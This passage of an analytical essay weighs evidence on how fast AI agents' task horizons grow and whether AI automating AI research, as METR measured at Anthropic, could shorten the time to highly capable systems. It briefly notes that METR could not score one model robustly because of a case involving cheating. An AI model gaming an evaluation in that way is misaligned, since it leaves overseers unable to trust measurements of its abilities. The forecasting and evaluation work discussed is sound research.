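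A jump may also explain why the December study put the break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Because the two fitted lines have to meet, the fit can approximate a jump only if the steeper line starts early. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of about three points in September would move the apparent break back to April. The leading score did rise by about four points that September.

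Reasoning may not be the cause, however. Over the same few months, companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power on each answer. A statistical test can't separate the effects of changes that happened together. A forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have drawn the steeper line, because there were no reasoning models to fit it to.

Epoch AI did not give a precise growth rate. On each of the three measures, several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines. These curves can give similar forecasts for the next six months but still imply different speeds today, and they diverge further over the years that a forecast of the window must cover. The study therefore gives good reason not to use the slow pace of 2023 as a guide, but it doesn't determine what to use instead.

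WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and companies have not emphasised these conditions in recent training. If that is the reason, the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of work that companies train for, especially coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

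### Did ability speed up, or only the scores?

Gregory Lewis, who has worked as a contractor for Forethought, argues that nobody can say whether AI is accelerating, because ability has no natural scale. Acceleration only makes sense if equal distances on a chart represent equal improvements, as they do on a thermometer but not necessarily on the ECI. The index assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same shape, and this assumption largely determines the distances between models.

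Time horizons have a real unit, but Lewis thinks that treating them as amounts of ability leads to absurd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice as long as Claude Opus 4.5's, so on that scale one version update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. Taking logarithms removes the absurdity, but it also changes the shape of the trend. Stretching the scale in the right places can turn any rising curve into a straight line.

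The TasteVal results support Lewis. The same models in the same experiments showed a clear break in one measure of research ability and no significant break in another. This can happen because scores rise more slowly as an experiment goes on, so a slightly better method can save a lot of computing time. Claude Opus 5.5's final scores were only 14% better than the experts', relative to a simple baseline, but its compute multiplier was 2.3. Neither measure is wrong, so whether research ability is accelerating depends on which one is used.

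A forecast of the window can avoid much of this problem because it predicts a date. If agents can replace a company's engineers once they reach a work-year horizon, stretching the scale doesn't change when they reach it. It only changes which line the forecaster extrapolates, and forecasters can compare those lines by how well they predict new models, as Epoch AI did. They still need to know which horizon is enough to replace the engineers, and they can't learn that from better statistics.

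If a distorted scale caused the apparent break, all models should seem to speed up when they reach the same score, whatever the date. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models allow a partial check. The two groups overlapped in their ECI scores, but the reasoning models improved much faster. Stretching the scale would change both lines where they overlap, so it can't easily explain the difference.

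Lewis offers a more specific possible explanation, which is that new benchmarks may have tilted the index in favour of reasoning models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models are good at. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 or later separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do.

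*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) offers some independent support. It measured how much of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks a single common factor could explain. This share peaked in early 2024 and then fell, which suggests that one number became a poorer summary of ability at about the time the ECI appeared to speed up. It tested for this change with a cumulative sum, a running total of departures from the average that drifts away from zero when the average shifts. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.004). But each value in the series shares nearly all its data with the one before, and according to the paper, the test cannot properly distinguish a gradual trend from a sudden change.

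The three measures that accelerated also don't confirm the acceleration independently, because some of their benchmarks overlap. The mathematics index combines various contests with MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier, and those three were also used in the ECI. METR's tasks are more separate, but Lewis suspects a similar problem there. METR's original suite combined very short software tasks with longer ones. An agent must get many steps right to finish a long task, so a small improvement at each step produces a large improvement overall. Steady progress would then look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks, which also happened around 2024.

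Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if newer benchmarks really were sharper and the index had adjusted for it correctly. For time horizons, the objection also matters less to a forecast of the window than it seems. The best models' horizons have kept doubling every four months or less since early 2025, entirely on longer tasks. Even if the shortest tasks made earlier progress look slow, the recent pace is still the better guide to progress on long tasks. The ECI isn't measured in human working time, so its recent slope could be exaggerated.

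Another objection is that plotting only record-setting models can make progress look faster than it is when companies release models more often. Record-holders are usually a little lucky as well as good, and more releases give more chances for a lucky result. Epoch AI's April study therefore prepared the data in four ways. One used only records. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two used the best score available on each day, either as steps or with straight lines between records, so that a burst of releases didn't count for more than the time it covered. The main conclusions were the same for all four, which convincingly answers the objection.

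Changes to the task suite are harder to deal with. METR's January 2026 revision of its suite shortened the measured doubling time and raised GPT-5's horizon by 0.63 doublings. In the example where the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, each release adds 0.27 doublings to the gap, so a change of tasks can shift a model's measured horizon more than two releases of real acceleration would.

Tests for a break should use one suite throughout, or run enough of the same models on both suites to measure the difference between them. Epoch AI's April study used a single version of METR's suite. METR's latest results come from the new TH2 suite, so a forecaster who added them to the older series could find a break where the two meet even if progress had not changed speed.

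## Is growth exponential, faster than exponential, or levelling off?

A forecaster who knows the current doubling time still has to decide whether horizons will keep doubling at that pace, double faster each time, or level off. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves, covering all three possibilities, to METR's results up to GPT-5.2 and found that they explained the past about equally well. The 50% horizon reaches 125 years around July 2032 on an exponential curve and around December 2029 on a faster-than-exponential one. On a curve that levels off, it almost never gets there.

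*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, compares two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers. They fit METR's 80% horizons almost identically, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

### One number for the shape of the trend

Suppose the next doubling takes a time T, and each later doubling takes a fraction k less time than the one before. The doublings then take T, T × (1 − k), T × (1 − k)² and so on. Adding up the first n of them gives

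time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − k)^n) ÷ k

When k is zero, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When k is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is superexponential. When k is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months (T) and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (k = 0.1), the 11 doublings from a one-hour horizon to a work-year take about 25 months, compared with 40 months for steady doubling.

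| Each doubling takes | Months from 1 hour to a work-month | To a work-year | To 100 work-years | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 37 | 66 | 157 | never |
| the same time | 27 | 40 | 63 | never |
| 5% less | 23 | 31 | 43 | 72 |
| 10% less | 19 | 25 | 30 | 36 |
| 20% less | 15 | 16 | 18 | 18 |

If k is positive, infinitely many doublings fit within T ÷ k, which is 36 months when k is 0.1, so the choice of closing threshold matters much less. Moving the threshold from a work-month to 100 work-years adds 37 months to the window under steady doubling, but only 11 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

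### METR's case for an exponential

For its March 2025 paper, METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models released since early 2019, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. But those two are extreme alternatives. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before on a straight line (k = −1), and half as long on the simplest hyperbola (k = 0.5). The comparison is good evidence against both, but provides little evidence for or against a k of 0.1 or −0.1. Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves also did not rule out several steepening ones.

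METR rejected a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, because it saw no sign of growth slowing. It also pointed out that small changes in the early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The reason is that, far below the ceiling, a logistic curve is almost exactly

horizon = ceiling × e^(growth rate × (date − inflection date))

The inflection date is when the curve stops getting steeper. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later barely changes the curve well below the ceiling, so ceilings of 100 and 200 hours fit about equally well until agents get close to one of them. A forecaster who sees no slowdown can infer that any ceiling is not near, but can't rule one out.

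### A forecast of levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the slowdown had already begun. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and the curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

This result depends heavily on how they measured error. They chose the curve that minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves. METR uses the logarithms of the horizons, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Without logarithms, predicting a horizon of zero for a model that really had five minutes would add only 25 squared minutes to the total, while missing GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by just 10% would add almost 190. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models. Plotted in hours, their horizons rose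 in an almost straight line, which looks like the middle of a sigmoid.

Ge and colleagues calculated an average squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error. They also tested the sigmoid only on the data they used to fit it.

The ceiling is twice the curve's value at the inflection date, because a sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at that point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that, on METR's original task suite, o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 1 hour 50 minutes in July. The curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes at the inflection date in early June, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

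Seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, already above the preprint's ceiling. The interval for that estimate began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so the ceiling could still have been right. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's David Rein warned, in a remark Understanding AI quoted, that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", but even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

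The sigmoid forecast was wrong, even though METR's change of task suite explains part of the jump. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the forecast's ceiling by the same percentage gives about 5 hours 10 minutes. That is still below the interval for Claude Mythos Preview in May, which ran from 8.5 to 55 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about 12 times the original ceiling.

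Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, which separates the ability of the base model from the gains due to reasoning:

horizon = a × base ability × (1 + b × reasoning ability)

Here a and b are constants, and each ability follows its own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This model stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off.

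It has also failed, though the check is rougher. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, it would have been just under seven hours in early July 2026. Reasoning would by then have been about halfway to its ceiling, so if base ability had already levelled off, the horizon could at most have doubled once more, to about 13 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is three times that maximum.

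METR's chart could also have levelled off while agents kept improving. Claude Mythos Preview was already at the upper end of what METR could measure, and Metavert reports that METR could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a case involving cheating. Without the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced, the chart would have flattened somewhere above 16 hours.

### Does growth depend on breakthroughs?

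The idea behind these forecasts could still be right even though the forecasts failed. Ge and colleagues proved a result about several technologies whose effects multiply, each following a sigmoid with a later inflection than the one before. On a logarithmic scale the effects add, and each technology contributes steady growth until its inflection and very little afterwards. If three technologies start out growing at the same rate, total growth falls to two-thirds of its original rate when the first levels off, to a third when the second does, and to almost nothing when the third does.

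Steady growth therefore needs new technologies to replace those that no longer bring much improvement. Ge and colleagues think reasoning did this for language models when larger training runs were becoming too expensive. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that similar breakthroughs will keep arriving. *Position*, a later version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the original claims and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

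The aircraft speed record is an example of such growth ending. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how each generation of engines improved until it reached its limits and a better technology replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody would pay for the next generation. But the essay mainly argues that people often predict a levelling off far too early. For example, the United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling.

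For a process that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form,

chance of lasting another B years = A ÷ (A + B)

where A is the trend's age. If AI's current trend began in 2019, it is about seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%.

The chance that the current pace lasts through the window depends on when that pace began. Going from a working week to a work-year takes about 20 months at this pace. If the pace dates from the apparent break in April 2024, it is 32 months old and has a 62% chance of lasting another 20 months. Counting from 2019 raises the chance to 82%. The rule doesn't predict whether the trend would end by slowing down or by speeding up. It is a reasonable starting point, but evidence about computing power and algorithms should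 count for more.

### Why doublings might get easier

One argument for superexponential growth is that very long tasks require few skills beyond those needed for long ones. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require more specialised knowledge, but going from one-year to two-year projects mostly requires getting better at planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, and those skills carry over between projects.

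AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, suggests that going from one week to one year might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. Each step is between five and six doublings, so this corresponds to a k of a little over 0.1.

titotal thinks the opposite is at least as plausible. An amateur following tutorials might manage a one-week job, while a one-year job takes someone with years of experience. Language models also learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Neither side has measurements to settle this. Fithian's work shows that some doublings really are easier than others, but the easy ones he found were between 2 and 30 minutes.

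The other argument is that steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon, so if an agent ever matches humans on tasks of every length, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. In its January note, METR calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how strong the effect will be. Different assumptions about the effect can move the AI Futures Project's date for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

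The argument has a gap, because METR's 50% horizon depends on an agent's success rate, not on how that rate compares with people's. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a fatal mistake for each hour a task would take a person. Its chance of success falls to 50% on tasks of about 693 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but only an error rate of zero makes it infinite. People fail at long tasks too, so an agent could match their success rate at every task length and still have a finite 50% horizon.

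*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The paper suggests that models will match humans on tasks of every length around 2026 or 2027. But this is weak evidence for such an early date, because METR's testers often failed for irrelevant reasons, which makes people look less reliable on long tasks than they are.

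Even if the end-point argument is right, a forecaster can't use it to predict when growth will depart from steady doubling. That might not happen until horizons are far longer than a work-year, after the window has closed.

### The dispute over AI 2027

In one of its two forecasting methods, AI 2027 gave about 40% probability to a superexponential curve. The curve started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months. titotal objected that AI 2027 gave little justification for the 10% figure and allowed for no uncertainty in it, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

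titotal also pointed out that the infinite date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A forecaster could start from a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes, and the curve would still reach infinity on the same day. Eli Lifland and his co-authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because their argument links the ease of doubling to the length of the tasks. On their curve, an agent with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling. This reply does answer the objection, but it makes the forecast depend even more on estimating today's doubling time correctly.

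They also conceded that the curve matched past horizons poorly. They blamed this mainly on a bug in how the model handled AI's contribution to its own research, and fixing it moved their forecast about nine months later. They agreed that their original case for superexponential growth was underdeveloped, but after reconsidering, they concluded that they should have given such growth more than 45% probability. They chose a middle estimate for k of 0.08.

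Later results count against the original curve. titotal calculated that, with one forecaster's middle estimates and the research speed-up included, the curve would reach an 80% horizon of six weeks, or about 250 working hours, by mid-2026. In May 2026 the top of METR's range for Claude Mythos Preview was 55 hours, even at 50% reliability. This rules out a very steep curve, but not a gentler one.

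By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues counted the disagreement over whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially among the "huge weaknesses" of using horizons to forecast an Automated Coder. Partly for this reason, they now prefer to forecast from coding uplift, where they expect the shape of the curve to matter much less. They found it somewhat encouraging that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates.

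### How much does the shape matter now?

The newest results are still too uncertain to show whether the doubling time is steady or shrinks by 10% with each doubling (a k of 0.1). Horizons rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, or one doubling every 3.7 months. At a steady pace, they would reach a working week about 11 months after Claude Opus 4.5. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, they would reach it after about eight months. This three-month difference is far too small to detect, because the uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon alone equals nearly eight months of progress.

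The shape of the growth curve hardly matters to a forecaster who ends the window when agents can do work-month tasks. Starting from tasks that take a working week, agents would reach that threshold in seven to eight months whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same time or 10% more. Reaching a work-year would take 16, 20 or 26 months respectively. Reaching 100 work-years would take 26, 44 or 80 months, so anyone using a threshold that distant has to make a judgment about the curve's shape that METR's data can't yet support.

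## Would AI doing AI research end the window early?

Agents already help build the next agents. If better agents speed up research, and faster research produces better agents sooner, doubling times will keep shrinking and the window will close earlier than a steady trend implies. How much earlier depends on how fast the extra labour from AI grows compared with the difficulty of finding further improvements.

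### The feedback equation

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces ideas. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study the version for AI research:

rate of improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how strongly progress responds to labour, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues' model has the same form, with experimental computing power in place of labour. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

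growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, E rises in proportion to A, because better software supplies more labour. When A then doubles, the extra labour multiplies its growth rate by 2^λ, and the extra difficulty divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and is exponential if r is exactly 1. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

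Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 and divides it by 2.01, so growth becomes 1.31 times as fast and the next doubling takes 24% less time. Their starting growth rate would double software quality in 4.5 months if it stayed constant, which is close to the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated.

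Because growth speeds up, the first doubling takes 3.9 months, the second 3.0 and the third 2.3. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into 16.65 months, at which point the equation diverges. The table shows how much the time to divergence depends on r, with β and the starting growth rate held fixed.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Equation diverges after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | never |
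| 1 | the same | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 64 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 32 months |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 6 months |

### Why the equation doesn't give a date

One month before the equation diverges, software quality would double in a week. A day before, doubling would take less than six hours. No company could train and test a new model that quickly, so the equation must stop being accurate earlier. Li and colleagues took their values of λ and β from a September 2026 University of Cambridge working paper by Chan, Winter and others, who also treat infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down.

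The equation leaves out computing power and data. It also assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up work on the next. Li and colleagues proved that in their model any fixed delay before an improvement takes effect, however short, prevents divergence. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the total number of doublings would eventually double about every six months. Even without a delay, the random timing of discoveries would spread the date of divergence over a range.

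For forecasting the window, the infinity matters less than the calculation's starting assumption that AI already does all the research, which is roughly what a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could do. The calculation is therefore little help in predicting when a window that ends with a SAR will close. It is more useful for estimating how long after a SAR the first Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive. Before a SAR arrives, AI does only some of the research, and forecasters need to know how much this help speeds up progress.

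### How large is r?

As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, when research effort grows steadily, software quality eventually grows r times as fast. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. The Cambridge paper builds on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

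Neither growth rate is well known. Central estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.9-fold to sixfold. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, and dividing the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of staff growth gives an r between 1.4 and 3.8. But this attributes all the progress to researchers, although their computing power grew much faster than their numbers. Attributing it all to computing power instead gives the ratio of about 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used. Companies hired people and bought chips in the same years, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which mattered more.

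METR's Tom Cunningham and colleagues calculated that algorithmic progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised effective research effort by about 17%. Based on reported productivity gains from AI, they estimated an increase of only about 9%, according to Jaffe and Sherburn. This suggests the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain progress, though the estimate leaves out any improvement in how well AI chooses experiments.

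With evidence this weak, a forecaster should seriously consider values of r both above and below 1. An r of 1.39 is a reasonable example, but planning around the 17 months it implies would be a mistake.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence on how much AI speeds up research before full automation. The AI Futures Project moved its expected date for a SAR into 2027, based more on this assessment than on any other source.

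METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

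The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of one of Anthropic's model cards. Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimates that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

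Other reasonable analyses of the same data, such as those that make different assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are, give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The speed-up is also hard to see in released models. Epoch AI finds that the best public scores have risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. That is close to Anthropic's earlier pace, although the two indices are not directly comparable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public record could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. If that is right, the window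 is closing faster for internal models than for public ones.

### What METR had to judge

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR based this judgment on the index and on evidence it could not publish, and would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The cause of the speed-up is less certain than its size. METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of it, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

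METR disclosed two other facts that affect how much weight the assessment deserves. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic's estimates were similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic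 risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's estimates and METR's assessment are not independent, because both rely on Anthropic's data.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. If AI causes only half of the increase, the figure falls to 1.45, which is still more than Tadepalli's calculation allows. If METR's ratio for all developers replaces the 1.9, an 80% share gives 1.3.

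Lifland and colleagues also point out that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Suppose half of past progress came from algorithms and half from training compute, and AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. Algorithmic progress would then have to be 2.4 times as fast. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling research labour speeds up algorithmic progress by only 46%, so researchers would have to be about five times as productive.

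That is much more than Kokotajlo's median guess in August, when he thought AI made software engineers about twice as productive. By the same formula, doubling all research labour would speed up overall progress by only 23%. Either AI helps researchers in ways that estimates of coding speed miss, or its share of the speed-up is well below 80%.

METR's interviews give some support to the first explanation. One researcher used to need a day or two to code and run certain ideas, and now tries more of them because agents do that work. Another gives agents up to ten ideas at once. Others collect measurements that used to require too much effort. None of this shows up in a comparison of how long the same task takes with and without AI. But a few interviews aren't enough to show that these changes account for a factor of five, so the 1.7 should count as a high estimate.

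### Faster coding is not faster progress

Figures on how much AI companies use their own agents are often more dramatic than METR's. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to a company securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026. Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so progress sped up far less than code output did.

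Benchmarks of coding ability have a similar problem. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that it is unclear how much more productive real research becomes as scores improve, because companies have to fit the tools into existing work. Most of these benchmarks also test software engineering, rather than whether AI can come up with research ideas or choose between them.

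Asking researchers how much AI helps them isn't reliable either. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

The AECI avoids much of this difficulty because it measures the models that the research produced. It can still mislead, because most of its tasks have clear answers, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR is unsure how well the scores reflect broader ability. But the gap between 45 times the code and twice the progress is a good reason to prefer measuring results to measuring activity.

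### Do the hardest tasks set the pace?

If AI speeds up only some parts of research, the remaining parts take up more and more of the time. Suppose research consists of steps that follow one another. Then

overall speed = 1 ÷ (share of time on unchanged steps + share on faster steps ÷ their speed-up)

If AI made 90% of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research could be at most ten times as fast. Making coding a thousand times faster instead of a hundred would barely help.

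Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company's own models made the ratings used for this estimate. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times would therefore require AI to help substantially with the work that people still lead.

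METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Those parts could hold progress back for years. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows that the share of work AI hasn't changed can shrink quickly. That work limits how fast research can go at a given level of automation, but the objection weakens as that level rises.

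METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This supports the case for a short window, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

Choosing experiments is one of the tasks most likely to delay automation. TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, tests it separately from coding. A model or a human expert proposes each experiment and interprets the result, while the same coding agent always does the programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

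The experts still had some better habits. The strongest ones measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not attempted the version with hidden scoring. But real research rarely comes with a reliable score, so TasteVal probably overstates how well models would do in a laboratory.

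None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. Progress could slow if further gains require original ideas. However, none of the human experts' submissions contained a new component either, so the result doesn't show that people are more original. TasteVal also supplies the problem, and choosing a worthwhile one may be the harder part of research taste.

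### Do experiments have to wait for computing power?

Even perfect researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, labour accounts for about 55% of the combined effect of doubling both labour and computing power. Suppose r is 1.39 when both grow together, as they did in the past. If only labour grew, r would fall to about 0.76. Each doubling of software quality would then take longer than the last, so the explosion would not happen.

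Choosing experiments better could change this. A researcher who needs half as many chip-hours to reach a result gains as much as one who gets twice as many chips. In the same example, r rises back to 1 if efficiency at choosing experiments doubles about every 12 months while software quality doubles every 4.5 months. TasteVal's earlier doubling time of 14 months is slightly too long, but its doubling time of three months since December 2025 is easily short enough.

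This comparison assumes that results from a single chip carry over to the huge parallel experiments that companies run, which nobody has shown. TasteVal may also exaggerate the gain, since models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. There is some evidence that agents can replace experiments with more thinking. Claude Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as efficient when it was made to think for longer while its experiments ran, and it cost 53% more, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain.

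Jaffe and Sherburn also added their results to Cunningham and colleagues' model, which had fallen short of self-sustaining progress. In the updated model, progress sustains itself for most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only for the upper half of those values. If experiments take up more than about 30% of spending, it doesn't sustain itself at all.

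With the same substitution in the AI Futures Model, the chance that better research taste alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts, but the results show how strongly the predicted speed of an intelligence explosion depends on research taste, which researchers have only begun to measure.

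### How much shorter would the window be?

METR's current estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months already includes whatever help AI gave in building the models METR tested. A forecaster who halves that doubling time because Anthropic is moving twice as fast would count some of that help twice. The window would shorten further if AI development kept speeding up.

The table shows how long agents would take to progress from a one-week horizon if the pace of doublings doubled over each coming year. METR estimates that roughly this happened at Anthropic over the past year.

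| Closing horizon | Steady 3.6-month doublings | Pace doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 7 months | 6 months |
| One work-year | 20 months | 13 months |
| 100 work-years | 44 months | 22 months |

AI doing AI research would hardly affect a window that closes when agents reach a work-month, because they would get there before the extra speed had accumulated. They would reach a work-year about seven months sooner and 100 work-years in half the time. The right-hand column doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and r can be below 1 as long as companies keep automating more of their research. But the column extrapolates from a single year of acceleration at one company, which is too little evidence for a central forecast. Forecasters can reasonably treat it as a serious possibility and move their expected closing date part of the way towards the dates in that column.

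## What else would shorten or lengthen the window?

A new development can change the window's length by changing the doubling time or the closing horizon. At the current pace, agents' horizon would take 20 months to grow from a working week to a work-year. Halving the doubling time would shorten that by ten months, compared with only 3.6 months for halving the closing horizon.

AI-run research and the supply of chips mainly affect the doubling time. Most other developments affect the closing horizon, so they could easily fail to show up on METR's chart.

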